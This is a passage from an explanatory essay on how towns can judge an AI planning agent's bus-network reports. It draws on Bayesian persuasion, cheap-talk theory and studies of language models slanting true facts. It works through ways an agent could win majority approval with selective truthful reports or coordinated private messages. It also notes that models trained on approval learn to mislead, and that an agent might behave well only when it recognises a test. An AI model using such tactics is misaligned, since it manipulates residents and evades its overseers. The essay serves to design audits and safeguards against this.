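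Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, asked 800 people to act as managers and assign tasks to an AI system or a human worker. The participants knew how accurate each would be and how much the worker would enjoy the task compared with the alternative, on a scale from −100 to 100. In the first experiment, about 3.5 points of enjoyment made up for losing one percentage point of accuracy. In the second, the enjoyment needed rose from 3.0 points for low-stakes tasks to 6.1 for high-stakes ones. People cared more about sparing the worker an unpleasant task than about providing a pleasant one, except when the stakes were low.

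The worker's enjoyment is also an outcome for the worker, so a report could include it. The council could add a line on drivers' working conditions, for example, and residents could weigh that against shorter waits. The objection to phone tracking is harder to convert, because the parent dislikes the method itself. The earlier formula then needs another term:

$$V_i(p) = m_i(p) + \sum_o P(o \mid p)\, u_i(o)$$

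Here $m_i(p)$ is the value that person *i* places on the plan's methods. School families scored the plan at 0.6 and today's service at 0.4. If phone tracking counts for −0.3, the plan's score drops to 0.3 and they should reject it, even though its outcomes are better for them.

A good report should therefore mention any methods that residents might object to. The council could tell a real objection from a bad forecast by asking residents to compare two plans with the same outcomes, only one of which uses tracking. Someone who only thought tracking would make the buses less reliable should have no preference, but someone who objects to tracking itself will still prefer the plan without it.

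### Getting steadier answers

Defenders of outcome judgments have three main replies to the evidence on constructed preferences.

People can answer the same kind of question several times. Cox and Grether found in 1996 that preference reversals largely disappeared after people had priced the bets in five rounds of an auction and seen the results. The market feedback probably mattered as much as the practice. Residents can't get such feedback on a bus network that doesn't exist yet. Repetition without feedback averages out random variation, but it can't remove a bias that every version of the question shares.

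The council can also use *several framings*. It could tell some residents how many homes keep a stop and others how many lose one, or give everyone both descriptions and ask those whose answers differ to reconsider. If the answers still differ, the council can check whether the difference changes what the resident should support. The older resident from the earlier example valued the loss of her stop at −5 on one day and −10 on another. When the plan keeps 78% of homes near a stop, she should support it only if the loss is smaller than 7.5, so her vote is uncertain. When it keeps 84%, her risk halves and she should support it at either value. The council can then count her as a supporter without knowing which value is right.

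Finally, residents can *deliberate before answering*. In experiments James Druckman published in 2004, framing effects shrank or disappeared when people also read the opposite framing, or discussed the problem with people who had read a different one. Discussion among people who had all read the same framing reduced the effects less reliably. Residents should therefore discuss the report in groups whose members have read different framings of it. Deliberation also changes opinions, as it does in citizens' assemblies, and the new opinions are not necessarily better just because they are more stable.

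### The missing experiment

The most useful experiment would have the same people judge the same plans from their steps and from their consequences, then live with the results. Existing work covers only parts of this. Planorama's participants lived with their plans for three minutes at most and never saw a forecast. The shoppers who tested the chatbot trained on simulated hindsight learned how their purchase turned out, but they didn't judge a plan. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants decided which of an agent's actions to allow, then reviewed a list of the actions it had carried out and marked any they hadn't wanted. They did not experience the effects of those actions.

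A group of towns could run the full experiment with small pilots. For each bus route, an agent would draft two changes. Residents would read the planned steps for one pair of changes and a report of the consequences for another pair, in random order, and say which change in each pair they expected to prefer. The town would pick one change at random, run it for twelve weeks, and then run the other. Finally, residents would say which one they wanted to keep.

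The reports would have to contain the agent's real forecasts, including the errors. A perfect forecast would give consequence reports an unfair advantage, because no town will ever have one. Some reports should also describe the methods, to show how much the methods affect residents' judgments.

Researchers would need about 370 independent judgments per format to distinguish 55% accuracy from 65% with reasonable confidence. Neighbours who ride the same bus don't give independent judgments, so the study would need to include many bus routes as well as many people.

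The study would also need a way to decide who was right. People may get used to whichever bus service they have, and the final question could bias their answers, as the earlier questions might. The researchers could ask the final question in more than one way and compare the answers with how often each person took the bus.

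## Whether a single true report can mislead a group

Residents who judge outcomes well still depend on whoever describes the outcomes to them. The shortened bus report, which left out walking distances, could mislead people who didn't notice the omission. More troublingly, economists have found that the members of a group can read a report with nothing false in it, know that its author wants their approval, reason perfectly, and still approve a plan that leaves every one of them worse off on average.

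### Persuading one reader with the truth

*Bayesian persuasion* is the study of how an informant who can't lie can still change a rational reader's decision by choosing what to find out. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) introduces the idea with a prosecutor who wants a conviction in every case. Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, and the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor has to report the full result of any investigation, but can choose which tests to run.

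Without a test, the judge acquits everybody. With a perfect test, she convicts the 30 guilty defendants. The prosecutor gets the most convictions with a test that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Each of these 60 defendants is as likely to be guilty as innocent, so the judge convicts them all, even though she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor chose the test to get convictions.

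The judge reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, the same number as if she ignored the test and acquitted everybody, so by her own standard the prosecutor's influence neither helps nor harms her.

A planning agent could do something similar by choosing what to simulate. If it tests timetables only on dry days, many that fail in the rain will pass along with any that work in all weather.

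### An express line for one of three corridors

*Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) shows that a group can do worse than the judge, using an example that fits the bus town. Suppose the agent proposes an express line along one of three corridors, which serve the north, the east and the south. Each corridor is equally likely to get the line, and residents vote before they know which one will. The area that gets the line gains 1.1, while the other two lose 1 each because they help pay for a bus they won't use.

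Without more information, every group expects (1.1 − 1 − 1)/3 = −0.3 and votes no. But suppose the agent truthfully names one corridor that won't get the line:

| What residents learn | North | East | South | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 3 to 0 against |
| Not the north | −1 | +0.05 | +0.05 | 2 to 1 for |
| Not the east | +0.05 | −1 | +0.05 | 2 to 1 for |
| Not the south | +0.05 | +0.05 | −1 | 2 to 1 for |
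| The line goes north | +1.1 | −1 | −1 | 2 to 1 against |

The two remaining groups now each have an even chance of getting the line, which is worth (1.1 − 1)/2 = +0.05 to each, so they vote yes. This happens whichever corridor the agent rules out, so the plan always passes. Each group gets −1 a third of the time and an expected +0.05 otherwise, for an average of −0.3. All three would have done better on average by voting no without reading the report.

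Full disclosure would also have protected them. Once everyone knows the route, two groups know they will lose, and they outvote the third.

The agent has to pick at random when it could truthfully rule out more than one area. If it always ruled out the east when it could, residents would know that the east was getting the line whenever the agent ruled out another area.

The agent doesn't need to know the route itself, however. In Alonso and Câmara's model, the informant is a politician who has no private information but designs a trial of a policy. The agent could likewise commission a road survey that can only rule corridors out. The council therefore has a reason to decide what a survey or pilot will measure, as well as where it takes place.

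### Disagreement and voting thresholds

The agent can do this because it needs only a majority, and the majority can be a different one each time. The losing voters are outvoted by people who are voting sensibly given what they know. Alonso and Câmara prove that if a majority would have refused without the report, the report that best serves the informant under majority rule never leaves a majority better off on average. It leaves a majority worse off whenever the informant has to win over different coalitions.

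A single true report can mislead even when all groups want the same decision. Suppose the agent proposes new scheduling software that has a 25% chance of working, in which case all three areas gain 1. Otherwise it fails in one of the three areas, each equally likely. That area loses 4, and the other two lose 0.2 each. If residents knew what would happen, they would all want to adopt the software if it was going to work and reject it if it wasn't.

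The agent now reports which two areas are safe from failure. If the software will work, all three are safe, and the agent leaves one out at random. When it reports that the east and the south are safe, there is still only a 25% chance that the software will work. But the east and the south each expect 0.25 × 1 − 0.75 × 0.2 = +0.1 and vote yes, while the north expects −2.75. The result depends heavily on the voting rule:

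| | Chance the plan passes | Average value to each area |
|---|---|---|
| No report | 0% | 0 |
| The agent's best report, majority vote | 100% | −0.85 |
| The agent's best report, unanimous vote | 42% | 0 |
| Full disclosure | 25% | +0.25 |

Under unanimity, the agent has to convince all three areas at once, so its report must screen out most of the failures. The agent will still let through as many as it can, and residents break even, like the judge. Alonso and Câmara prove more generally that under unanimity no voter does worse on average than by deciding without the report.

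They also identify when voters should prefer a higher threshold. If all voters agree on which facts make a plan better or worse, and a majority would refuse the plan without a report, then a majority of voters do at least as well under any higher threshold as under simple majority. If all voters would also make the same decision once they knew everything, unanimity is at least as good for every voter as any lower threshold.

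The express line meets neither condition, since good news for the north is bad news for the south. Requiring unanimity would still block it, because a group votes yes only if it thinks it has at least a 48% chance of getting the line, and at most two groups can believe this at once.

Like vetoes, a high threshold also blocks some good plans. In theory, the town could avoid this by promising to refuse any plan without full disclosure and deciding the rest by majority. But Alonso and Câmara doubt that voters would keep that promise. Once a fairly informative report has convinced a majority, that majority will want to approve the plan, and the minority will struggle to prove that the agent held something back. A two-thirds rule is also much easier to write than a rule requiring reports to be sufficiently informative.

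### How AI systems present true facts

None of these studies tested whether an AI agent would discover the express-line strategy, but there is good evidence that language models slant true information when given a goal.

The main test is in *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026), which uses 160 scenarios in which somebody has to make a decision, such as a family choosing health insurance. Each scenario has three facts in favour and three against. Twelve model configurations each summarised the facts twice, once with neutral instructions and once in a role with a goal, such as an enrolment specialist whose programme aims to enrol more families. The researchers never told the models to mislead anyone.

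The models included 99.6% of the unfavourable facts under neutral instructions and 98.5% when they had a goal. But 11 of the 12 moved favourable facts closer to the front, and all 12 chose wording that suited the goal. In one summary, a yearly maximum of $8,900 became "just $8,900", and a refusal to cover most out-of-network care became an "emergency safety net". A council that only checked whether the bus report contained all the important facts would miss this kind of slant.

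The effect was strongest in media, workplace and finance scenarios and close to zero for most models in legal ones, perhaps because legal writing follows stricter conventions. Larger models and models that reasoned before answering were not reliably more neutral. Stronger models have since replaced the ones tested, so the exact scores may be out of date.

Another AI model scored the wording, so the researchers also asked two people to compare 50 pairs of summaries without knowing which was which. For the pairs with the highest distortion scores, 56% of their judgments were that the summary with a goal gave a better impression than the facts justified, compared with 14% for the lowest-scoring pairs.

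In a case closer to the express line, Dogra and colleagues (2025) found that language models could write legislative amendments that were truthful but obscured who would benefit.

AI systems also make slanted writing easier to produce. *Information Design With Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the best wording is hard to work out by hand because people respond differently to the same words. The paper adds wording to the theory of persuasion and uses language models to search for phrases that work.

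### What slanted summaries do to readers

Summaries can change decisions even when nobody has given the model a goal. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa et al., 2025) found that models changed the sentiment of a text in 26% of their summaries, for example from neutral to positive, and gave too much weight to the beginning of the text in about 10% of cases. The researchers also had 70 people read either product reviews or AI summaries of them. According to ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy*, people said they would buy the product 84% of the time after reading a summary and 52% after reading an original review.

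The effect is very large, but it comes from a small study of a low-stakes choice. The models also didn't always make things sound better. In an earlier version of the work, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, the most common change in product reviews was from positive to neutral.

The effect on political opinions seems smaller. PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* describes an experiment in which people read about history on Wikipedia or in a chatbot's summary. Their opinions averaged 3.47 after Wikipedia and 3.57 after the summary, which is slightly more liberal.

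Deliberate framing has a clearer effect on policy choices. Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, asked 336 Americans how much the government should spend on defence, before and after a conversation with a chatbot. All the chatbots gave the same accurate facts about the budget, but one framed them to favour lower spending, another framed them to favour higher spending, and a third presented them neutrally. People's preferences moved in the direction of the framing they heard.

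Some participants moved the other way, however. A third of conservatives resisted the chatbot that favoured cuts, and more than half of liberals resisted the one that favoured increases. The study covered a single issue, used a model from 2024, and lost about a third of its recruits. Still, it suggests that a slanted report for a whole town would win over some groups and put off others, so its author would have a reason to write a different one for each group.

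### Misleading people without meaning to

An agent can produce a slanted report without wanting to deceive anyone. In the JANUS experiment, the models were following an instruction, and Giannouris and colleagues make no claim about what the models believed or intended. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts misleading output into fabrication, omission and *pragmatic distortion*, which includes quoting real sources out of context. Readers can form the same false impression whether the distortion was strategic or accidental.

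Training a model on human approval can also make it misleading. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) found that such training made models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. Evaluators with limited time accepted the models' wrong answers more often than before the training, by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming. The researchers had not tried to make the models misleading. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang et al., 2024) showed mathematically that when evaluators see only part of what an AI system did, the system can earn approval by making its work look better than it is or by spending effort on appearances.

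Later research has confirmed the problem and found partial remedies, such as the hindsight ratings that Liang and colleagues used and the critics that Kenton and colleagues trained. In a 2025 experiment summarised by Wise and colleagues, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a model's persuasiveness depends more on its later training and its instructions than on its size, and that more persuasive models can be less accurate.

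Training on approval could in principle produce the express-line strategy too. Councils would approve the plan every time the agent's report ruled out one corridor, and reject it when the report named the route. Training on those decisions would favour reports that rule out a corridor, even if the agent had never represented the idea of splitting a town into winners and losers.

Whether the slant is intended or a side effect matters when a council chooses a remedy. If the slant is a habit, the developer can measure it and train it away. But an agent that is trying to get its plan approved might avoid slanting its report whenever it recognises a test.

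### Assuming the worst about silence

The prosecutor commits to a test before knowing its result. An agent that already knows the facts and chooses which ones to report is in a weaker position, because readers can draw conclusions from what it leaves out.

In 1981, the economists Paul Milgrom and Sanford Grossman showed that this can force an informant to disclose everything. Suppose the share of homes that keep a nearby stop is equally likely to be 78%, 81%, 84%, 87% or 90%, and the agent can stay silent but can't lie. If residents took silence to mean the average of 84%, an agent whose figure was 87% or 90% would do better to report it. Silence would then mean 84% or less, with an average of 81%, so an agent whose figure was 84% would report it too. The same reasoning then applies to 81%, so only an agent whose figure was 78% would have nothing to gain by reporting it, and residents could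 infer that figure from its silence. Economists call this *unravelling*.

*What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) gives the example of a salesman who shows a chart on which one furnace has lower lifetime costs. A wary buyer would ask which charts he didn't bring.

Real readers are often less wary. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a game in which one player could withhold information but not falsify it. Players revealed good news and withheld bad news, and many readers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback. A town that votes on a new bus network once every ten years won't get much of such feedback.

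An agent may also leave something out because it lacks the information. For example, it may never have computed the noise from night-time charging, and it may be unable to prove that it doesn't know. If residents treat every omission as bad news, they will punish agents that lack information as well as those that hide it.

Groups may also disagree about what the worst news is. If the agent rules out the east, the worst news for the north is that the south gets the line, and the worst news for the south is that the north gets it. If each group assumed its own worst case, both would vote no and the strategy would fail. But groups that always assumed the worst would also reject good plans. If the winning group gained 3 instead of 1.1, each group would expect to gain 0.33 from the line before anyone knew the route, yet all of them would vote no.

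### Adding a second informant

The council could reward a rival agent for reporting what the first one leaves out. Debate experiments suggest that such critics can help people judge factual claims, but a second agent can also make the first one disclose less.

*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that the effect depends on the burden of disclosing or concealing information. Suppose the agent has evidence that its plan has a 70% chance of working, while residents would assume 60% if it said nothing. Publishing the evidence would raise their estimate by 10 points. But if a rival is also going to report, the agent can expect the rival's findings to move residents closer to the truth anyway, say to 66% on average. Publishing would then add only 4 points. If the agent considers the effort of checking and certifying the evidence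 equivalent to losing 5 points, it will stay silent.

The rival reasons in the same way, so each may disclose less than it would alone. Kartik and colleagues find that readers can be worse off with two informants than with one, even if the two want opposite decisions.

The effect reverses when concealment is costly, for instance because an auditor may discover it and impose a fine. An informant that hides bad news expects the other informant's report to undo much of the benefit, so it has less reason to hide it. Each informant therefore discloses more than it would alone, and readers always gain. If neither disclosure nor concealment costs anything, a second informant doesn't change what the first one reveals, but readers get more information.

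A town should therefore make information easy to disclose and hard to conceal before it hires a second agent. The model also assumes that the informants have independent evidence, which two agents built on the same language model might not have.

Full disclosure isn't always best for voters either. Sun, Schram and Sloof (2022), in *Public Persuasion in Elections*, find that two media outlets with opposite aims can force full disclosure before a referendum, but that this generally doesn't maximise voters' total welfare. For example, if rival agents reveal the route of the express line that gives its winners 3, two groups vote it down, although the third would have gained more than those two would have lost. The fault here lies with majority voting. Hiding the route would be a poor solution because the town would have to trust whoever decided what to hide.

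### Fixed templates

The council can take many of these choices away from the agent by requiring every report to follow the same template. The results from JANUS suggest that a list of required facts would not be enough. The template should also fix the order of the facts, require numbers instead of adjectives, and show today's service next to the plan, as the original bus table did.

It should also ask for exact figures. Sun and colleagues find that, in large elections, an informant can often do best by giving precise figures within a middle range and only "above" or "below" outside it. For example, an agent might report that residents of one street will walk 350 m to a stop, but say only "over 500 m" for another street where the true distance is 1,200 m.

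For plans with winners and losers, the most useful line in a template would state the expected effect on each group and whether the agent knows which group will gain. If the agent knew the route, this line would immediately show that the express-line report was misleading. It would not help if the agent had avoided finding out the route, so the council also has to specify what the agent must investigate.

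Templates can't anticipate every harm. A box for "other effects" would let the agent report unexpected ones, but it would also let the agent choose its own words again.

Developers can reduce some slant in free text too. Alessa and colleagues tested 18 methods and found that those aimed at one specific problem could be effective. For example, one method summarises the beginning, middle and end of a text separately and gives each about the same space. But these methods don't guarantee that the original text was balanced.

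### Audits against the full plan

An auditor can compare the report with the plan itself. This catches omissions that no reader could notice, and it creates the cost of concealment that makes rival informants more useful. If hiding a fact is worth *B* to the developer and an audit finds it with probability *q*, a fine *F* deters concealment when

$$qF > B$$

With a 10% chance of discovery, the fine has to be more than ten times what the developer would gain.

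The chance that an audit finds a harm depends on how many of the plan's steps reveal it. If an auditor checks 30 of the 300 steps at random and only step 212 reveals that the Millside estate will lose its stop, the chance is 10%. If ten steps reveal the loss, the chance is about 66%. An AI critic could read all 300 steps, but it might fail to recognise which ones matter to residents.

True facts can also mislead AI auditors. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) found that models changed their recommendation in 32% of cases when researchers described the same probabilities as losses instead of gains. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) found that models often accepted conclusions that selected true statements suggested but didn't establish. Majority votes and a further AI judge did not correct most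 of these errors. A tool that checked whether any statement directly supported the conclusion raised the accuracy of the models' decisions by 6 to 29 percentage points. A council should therefore ask an AI auditor to point to the step that supports each claim, and give little weight to the auditor's overall impression of the report.

The council can also test an AI agent in a way it could not test a politician, by running it again on altered versions of the plan. The express line might go north in one version, east in another and south in a third. If the agent's report on every version would win a majority, the council learns that the vote would not depend on the facts. The test requires access to the agent and enough runs to allow for random variation. It could fail if the agent recognised that it was being tested, so the council should make the altered plans realistic and mix them with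 genuine requests.

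## Whether summaries tailored to different stakeholders can be kept consistent

A *tailored summary* is a version of the consequence report for one stakeholder group. An honest agent might write one to spare people details that don't concern them. But an agent that wants its plan approved also has a reason to write a separate version for each group, because a slanted report that wins over one group may put off another. Tailoring makes it harder for anyone to notice what the agent has left out.

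### The case for tailoring

*Towards Personalized Explanations for Health Simulations* (Giabbanelli and Agrawal, 2025) gives the example of a computer model that helps to choose a hospital's layout. Administrators want to know how a layout would affect staffing and patient flow, doctors want to know whether putting intensive care near the emergency room would keep delays short, and patients need to find their way around. The groups may also prefer different styles, such as bullet points for administrators and plain, sympathetic language for patients. A single summary can fail all of them, because laypeople struggle with the medical terms and doctors with the simulation methods. Few people want to search through tables of raw results instead.

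Giabbanelli and Agrawal propose showing each group a technically correct summary, finding out what its members need, and using the answers to guide a language model. They haven't tested this, and they know of no study that has examined which parts of a simulation to describe to which audience. They also warn that when a simplified model leaves out something critical, people may fill the gap with what they would like to be true. For example, an older resident whose summary doesn't mention bus stops may assume that her stop will stay.

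### Three true summaries

Suppose the agent writes these summaries of the original bus plan:

- *For shift workers:* The last bus will leave at 01:00 instead of 22:00, and the average wait will fall from 18 minutes to 11.
- *For school families:* The average wait will fall from 18 minutes to 11. The service will cost each household 215 euros a year, up from 200.
- *For older residents:* The average wait will be 7 minutes shorter, for an extra 15 euros a year per household.

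Every figure is correct, but none of the summaries mentions that the share of homes near a stop will fall from 90% to 78%. Whether they are consistent depends on which of four standards the council applies:

- *No contradictions.* All the summaries can be true at once. These three pass, since a rise from 200 to 215 euros is the same as an extra 15.
- *One evidence base.* Every statement comes from the same version of the same forecast. These pass again, because the agent took all the figures from one table.
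- *One omission rule.* The same rule determines what the agent may leave out of each summary. These fail. The agent could leave late buses out of the older residents' summary on the grounds that they don't care about them, but then it should have included access, which has a weight of 0.6 for them.
- *Recoverability.* Someone who reads the whole set can reconstruct the full consequence table. These fail, because the figures for access don't appear anywhere.

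A set of summaries can meet some of these standards and fail others. If the agent changed the plan between its March and June forecasts, then took the waits from the first and the costs from the second, the summaries might not contradict each other, but they would describe a network that nobody had proposed. If it added the lost stops only to the shift workers' summary, a reader of all three summaries could recover the table, but older residents would have to read the summary about night buses to learn that their own stops might close.

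Even an omission rule that sounds fair can lose information. Suppose each summary covers only the attribute its readers care about most. Shift workers then read about night service, school families about waits, and older residents about access. Nobody reads about the cost, although every group gives it a weight of 0.2 and its average weight across the town is the same as that of night service.

Omitting access from a shortened report that everyone read turned a tie into a clear win for the plan. But when a report is public, one reader who becomes suspicious can alert the whole town. With tailored summaries, residents who notice a gap may assume that the missing facts are in someone else's version.

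### What a second audience does to honesty

Economists use *cheap talk* to mean claims that speakers can make freely and listeners can't verify. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989), Farrell and Gibbons compared a speaker who addresses two audiences separately with one who addresses them together, and found that a second audience can make a speaker more or less honest.

Suppose only the agent knows whether its plan will use some spare driver hours at night or during the day. Shift workers will support the plan only if they believe the hours will be used at night, and older residents only if they believe the hours will be used during the day. The agent values a group's support at 3 if the group really benefits and at 1 if it doesn't, and it values opposition at 0. Support from a group that doesn't benefit might be worth less because misled supporters will turn against the plan later.

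In private, the agent would promise each group the hours regardless of the truth, because it benefits from a group's support even when that group won't get them. Both groups know this, so neither believes the promise. In public, the agent can win over only one group. If the hours really go to the day, saying so earns it 3 from older residents, while claiming they go to the night would earn it only 1 from shift workers. It therefore tells the truth, and both groups can believe it. Farrell and Gibbons call this *mutual discipline*.

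More generally, suppose there are two possible situations. Let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be what the speaker gains in each if one audience believes the truth instead of the opposite, and let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be the same for the other audience. An honest public statement is believable if

$$v_1 + w_1 \ge 0 \quad \text{and} \quad v_2 + w_2 \ge 0$$

In the example, both sums are 3 − 1 = 2. Honesty in private is harder to achieve, because it requires both *v*s to be positive for one audience and both *w*s for the other. A speaker that can be honest with each audience alone can therefore be honest with both together, but the reverse isn't true.

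A second audience can instead make the agent's reports less reliable, which Farrell and Gibbons call *subversion*. The agent might truthfully tell the council in private how many new buses the plan needs. But if a bus manufacturer is listening and will raise its prices when it hears a high number, the agent has a reason to understate it, and the council can no longer rely on what it hears. Letters of recommendation are private for a similar reason, since a writer may be less honest if the subject will read the letter.

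*Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* (Battaglini and Makarov, 2010) tested the theory on 48 Princeton students, with ten comparisons between a speaker with one listener and the same speaker with two. The speakers' honesty changed, or stayed the same, as the theory predicts in all ten, and the listeners' trust did so in eight. Listeners seemed to focus on their own relationship with the speaker and partly ignore the other listener. They improved with practice, but residents who vote on a bus plan once will not get that practice.

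According to *Lobbying with two audiences*, mutual discipline disappears when listeners can verify what they hear, and a speaker might then reveal everything to each audience in private but not in public. Farrell and Gibbons' argument for public statements therefore applies best to claims that nobody can check before the vote, such as an agent's assurance that it considered every alternative. Most of a bus summary consists of facts that people can check, and the argument for publishing those has a different basis.

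### Winning with different true facts

Political campaigns have long sent different messages to different voters. In 1960, John F. Kennedy's campaign gave African American churches two million copies of a pamphlet about his support for civil rights. Titova (2025), in *Targeted Advertising in Elections*, shows that targeted messages, even if all true, can win a vote that no public message could. The politician in the model can't lie but can be vague in different ways to different people.

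Suppose the agent's plan will move the whole bus timetable up to 50 minutes earlier or later, and residents consider every amount in that range equally likely. School families want the buses to run 10 minutes earlier, and shift workers want them 20 minutes later. Each group's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance from its ideal, and the plan needs both groups' support.

If both groups receive the same information, the plan can't pass, because any news that makes the change attractive to one group makes it unattractive to the other. But the agent can send each group its own message whenever that message is true:

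- *To school families:* The buses will run between 20 minutes earlier and 10 minutes later than today.
- *To shift workers:* The buses will run between 20 minutes earlier and 40 minutes later than today.

Each group's range is skewed just enough, towards earlier buses for families and later buses for shift workers, to make the plan as good for that group on average as today's timetable. If the change is between 20 minutes earlier and 10 minutes later, which has a probability of 30%, both messages are true and the plan passes. If shift workers wanted the buses 25 minutes later instead of 20, the agent could raise the probability of passing to about 34%, so it gains when the groups' preferences are further apart.

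The two messages come from the same evidence and don't contradict each other. But if shift workers also read the families' version, they learn that the buses will run at most 10 minutes later and on average 5 minutes earlier, so they vote no. Titova concludes that publishing every advertisement is the most effective remedy. Voters might still make mistakes, but they would all have the same information.

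### Messages for half the town

*Persuading part of an audience* (Salcedo, 2019) shows that an agent can also exploit private messages when all residents want the same thing. Suppose residents will support the plan if they think it has at least a 50% chance of working, but they put its chances at only 40%. The agent knows whether the plan will work. If it will, the agent tells everyone so. If it won't, the agent tells a randomly chosen bare majority of residents that it will.

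A resident who receives the message knows that it might be false. But she would certainly receive it if the plan worked, and would have only about a one-in-two chance of receiving it otherwise. Her estimate of the plan's chances therefore rises to

$$\frac{0.4}{0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.5} \approx 0.57$$

and she votes yes. The plan passes every time, although it works only 40% of the time.

The agent gains this power because it doesn't need to persuade everyone. If it needs a share *s* of the votes, it can raise recipients' estimates to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6*s*). A two-thirds rule lowers this to 0.5, which is barely enough for approval. Under a unanimity rule, the estimate stays at 0.4 and the plan fails. High thresholds offer some protection against private messages, as they do against a single misleading report.

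The agent in Salcedo's example lies when the plan won't work, so the council could catch it by comparing the messages with the forecast. But an agent could in principle get the same result without lying. It could send a leaflet about the colour of the new seats to everyone if the plan will work, and to a random half of the town if it won't. Residents who understood this pattern would learn exactly as much from receiving the leaflet as from the messages in Salcedo's example. All four standards concern what the summaries contain, so the council also needs to check who receives them.

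### Why private messages sometimes backfire

Wang (2015), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Multiple Receivers*, reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion, that an informant never does better with private messages than with public ones and may do worse. The results differ because Wang makes different assumptions about how the informant sends messages and how people vote.

Wang's informant can't coordinate the messages. It chooses a test that everyone knows about, and each voter privately sees the result of a separate run. Suppose the test is always positive if the bus plan will work, and positive two-thirds of the time if it won't. A resident who sees a positive result puts the plan's chance of working at 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3) = 0.5, which is just enough to vote yes. If the agent ran the test once and published the result, the plan would pass 80% of the time.

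Wang also assumes that voters think about when their vote would change the outcome. Suppose the other residents all vote according to their private results. One more vote matters only if the others are evenly split, which requires some of them to have seen negative results, and negative results never occur when the plan works. A resident should therefore vote no even after a positive result, because whenever her vote matters, the plan doesn't work. To persuade people who reason like this, the agent has to use a more informative test, which lets fewer bad plans through.

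In Salcedo's model, people care only about whether their own vote is right. If they reasoned like Wang's voters, Salcedo's scheme would fail too, because when the agent persuades a bare majority, every yes vote is decisive, and this happens only when the plan won't work. But an agent that can coordinate its messages can easily avoid this. In a town of 20,001 voters, it can send the message to 10,002 people instead of 10,001, so that no single vote changes the result.

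Kerman, Herings and Karos (2020) find the same pattern more generally in *Persuading Strategic Voters*. When the vote doesn't have to be unanimous and the informant wants voters to have no reason to depart from what their own message suggests, its best strategy ensures that no single vote ever decides the outcome. In *Discriminatory Persuasion*, Chan, Li and Wang (2015) also study coordinated messages and find that the informant's best strategy creates several possible winning coalitions, and voters can't tell from their own message which one they are in.

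An AI agent that writes every summary can easily coordinate them, so Salcedo's assumption about messages fits the town better than Wang's. Also, few residents are likely to work out when their vote would be decisive. The council could prevent coordination by having separate agents write the summaries without seeing each other's work, but this would make contradictions and uneven omissions more likely. Letting one agent write them all and publishing the whole set would be simpler.

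### Building every summary from the same evidence

*Who Are You Explaining To?* (Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that explains medical predictions to clinicians, patients and data scientists. For each case, the system starts from a fixed *explanation card* that records the prediction, such as a high risk of stroke, and how much each factor raised or lowered it. For each audience, one AI agent plans the explanation, another writes it, and a third checks it against the card and can send it back for revision up to twice.

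The checker is necessary because a shared card doesn't prevent errors. In one case, a draft for a patient listed high blood pressure and gender among the reasons for a positive prediction, although both had counted against it. The checker detected the error and sent the draft back.

The researchers used a language model to measure how much of the card survived in the final texts:

| | Clinicians | Data scientists | Patients |
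|---|---|---|---|
| Values of the factors | 100% | 99% | 0% |
| Direction of each factor's effect | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| Order of importance | 99% | 99% | 79% |

The system deliberately left the values out of the patients' texts. It also moved factors that patients could change, such as weight, up by an average of 0.6 places, and moved the others, such as age, down by 0.3. The loss of direction is more worrying, and a simpler rule-based check found that the patients' texts kept only 38% of the directions. Plain language doesn't seem to be the cause, because a language model that was merely told to write for patients, without the planning and checking, kept 99% of the directions by the first measure.

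Three AI judges matched every text to its intended audience. Fifteen people, five from each audience, also rated the texts. The lay readers who stood in for patients rated them 4.2 out of 5 for being understandable but 3.0 for increasing their trust in the system. Clinicians gave 4.7 for understandability and 4.1 for trust. The groups were too small for firm conclusions, and nobody tested whether readers made better decisions.

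For a bus plan, this design would give every summary the same evidence base and catch many contradictions. The summaries could still follow different rules about what to leave out, because the design deliberately treats audiences differently. It gives priority to things readers can change, which makes sense for a patient. But older residents can't change where the stops are, so the same policy would put the lost stops lower in their summary, even though they need that fact to decide how to vote. The system also checks each summary only against the card, not against the other summaries.

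*Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) describes a more general design pattern, "shared evidence with audience-specific views". Each view links its claims to a shared record that tracks versions, uncertainties and disagreements. A view also has to identify its simplifications and point readers to the supporting evidence or to an expert. When a claim changes, the people responsible review every view that depends on it.

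Suppose a debate about the Millside estate corrects the share of homes near a stop from 84% to 78%. The links would show which summaries still use the old figure. They would not flag the older residents' summary above, because it never mentioned access, so it has no link to the corrected claim. Links are therefore much better for finding outdated statements than for finding omissions.

Zhu and colleagues partly address inconsistency between summaries by making someone responsible for each explanation. In one of their hypothetical cases, a community is comparing energy investments, and the public view omits uncertainty that appears in the technical view. A named person must correct or withdraw the public view, and the decision-making body considers whether to reopen the question. They also suggest testing whether participants can explain a trade-off in an unfamiliar case and fairly describe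 a reason for the opposing choice. They haven't tested the approach itself, and they note that keeping many views up to date takes substantial resources and that people can come to treat a shared record as the official interpretation.

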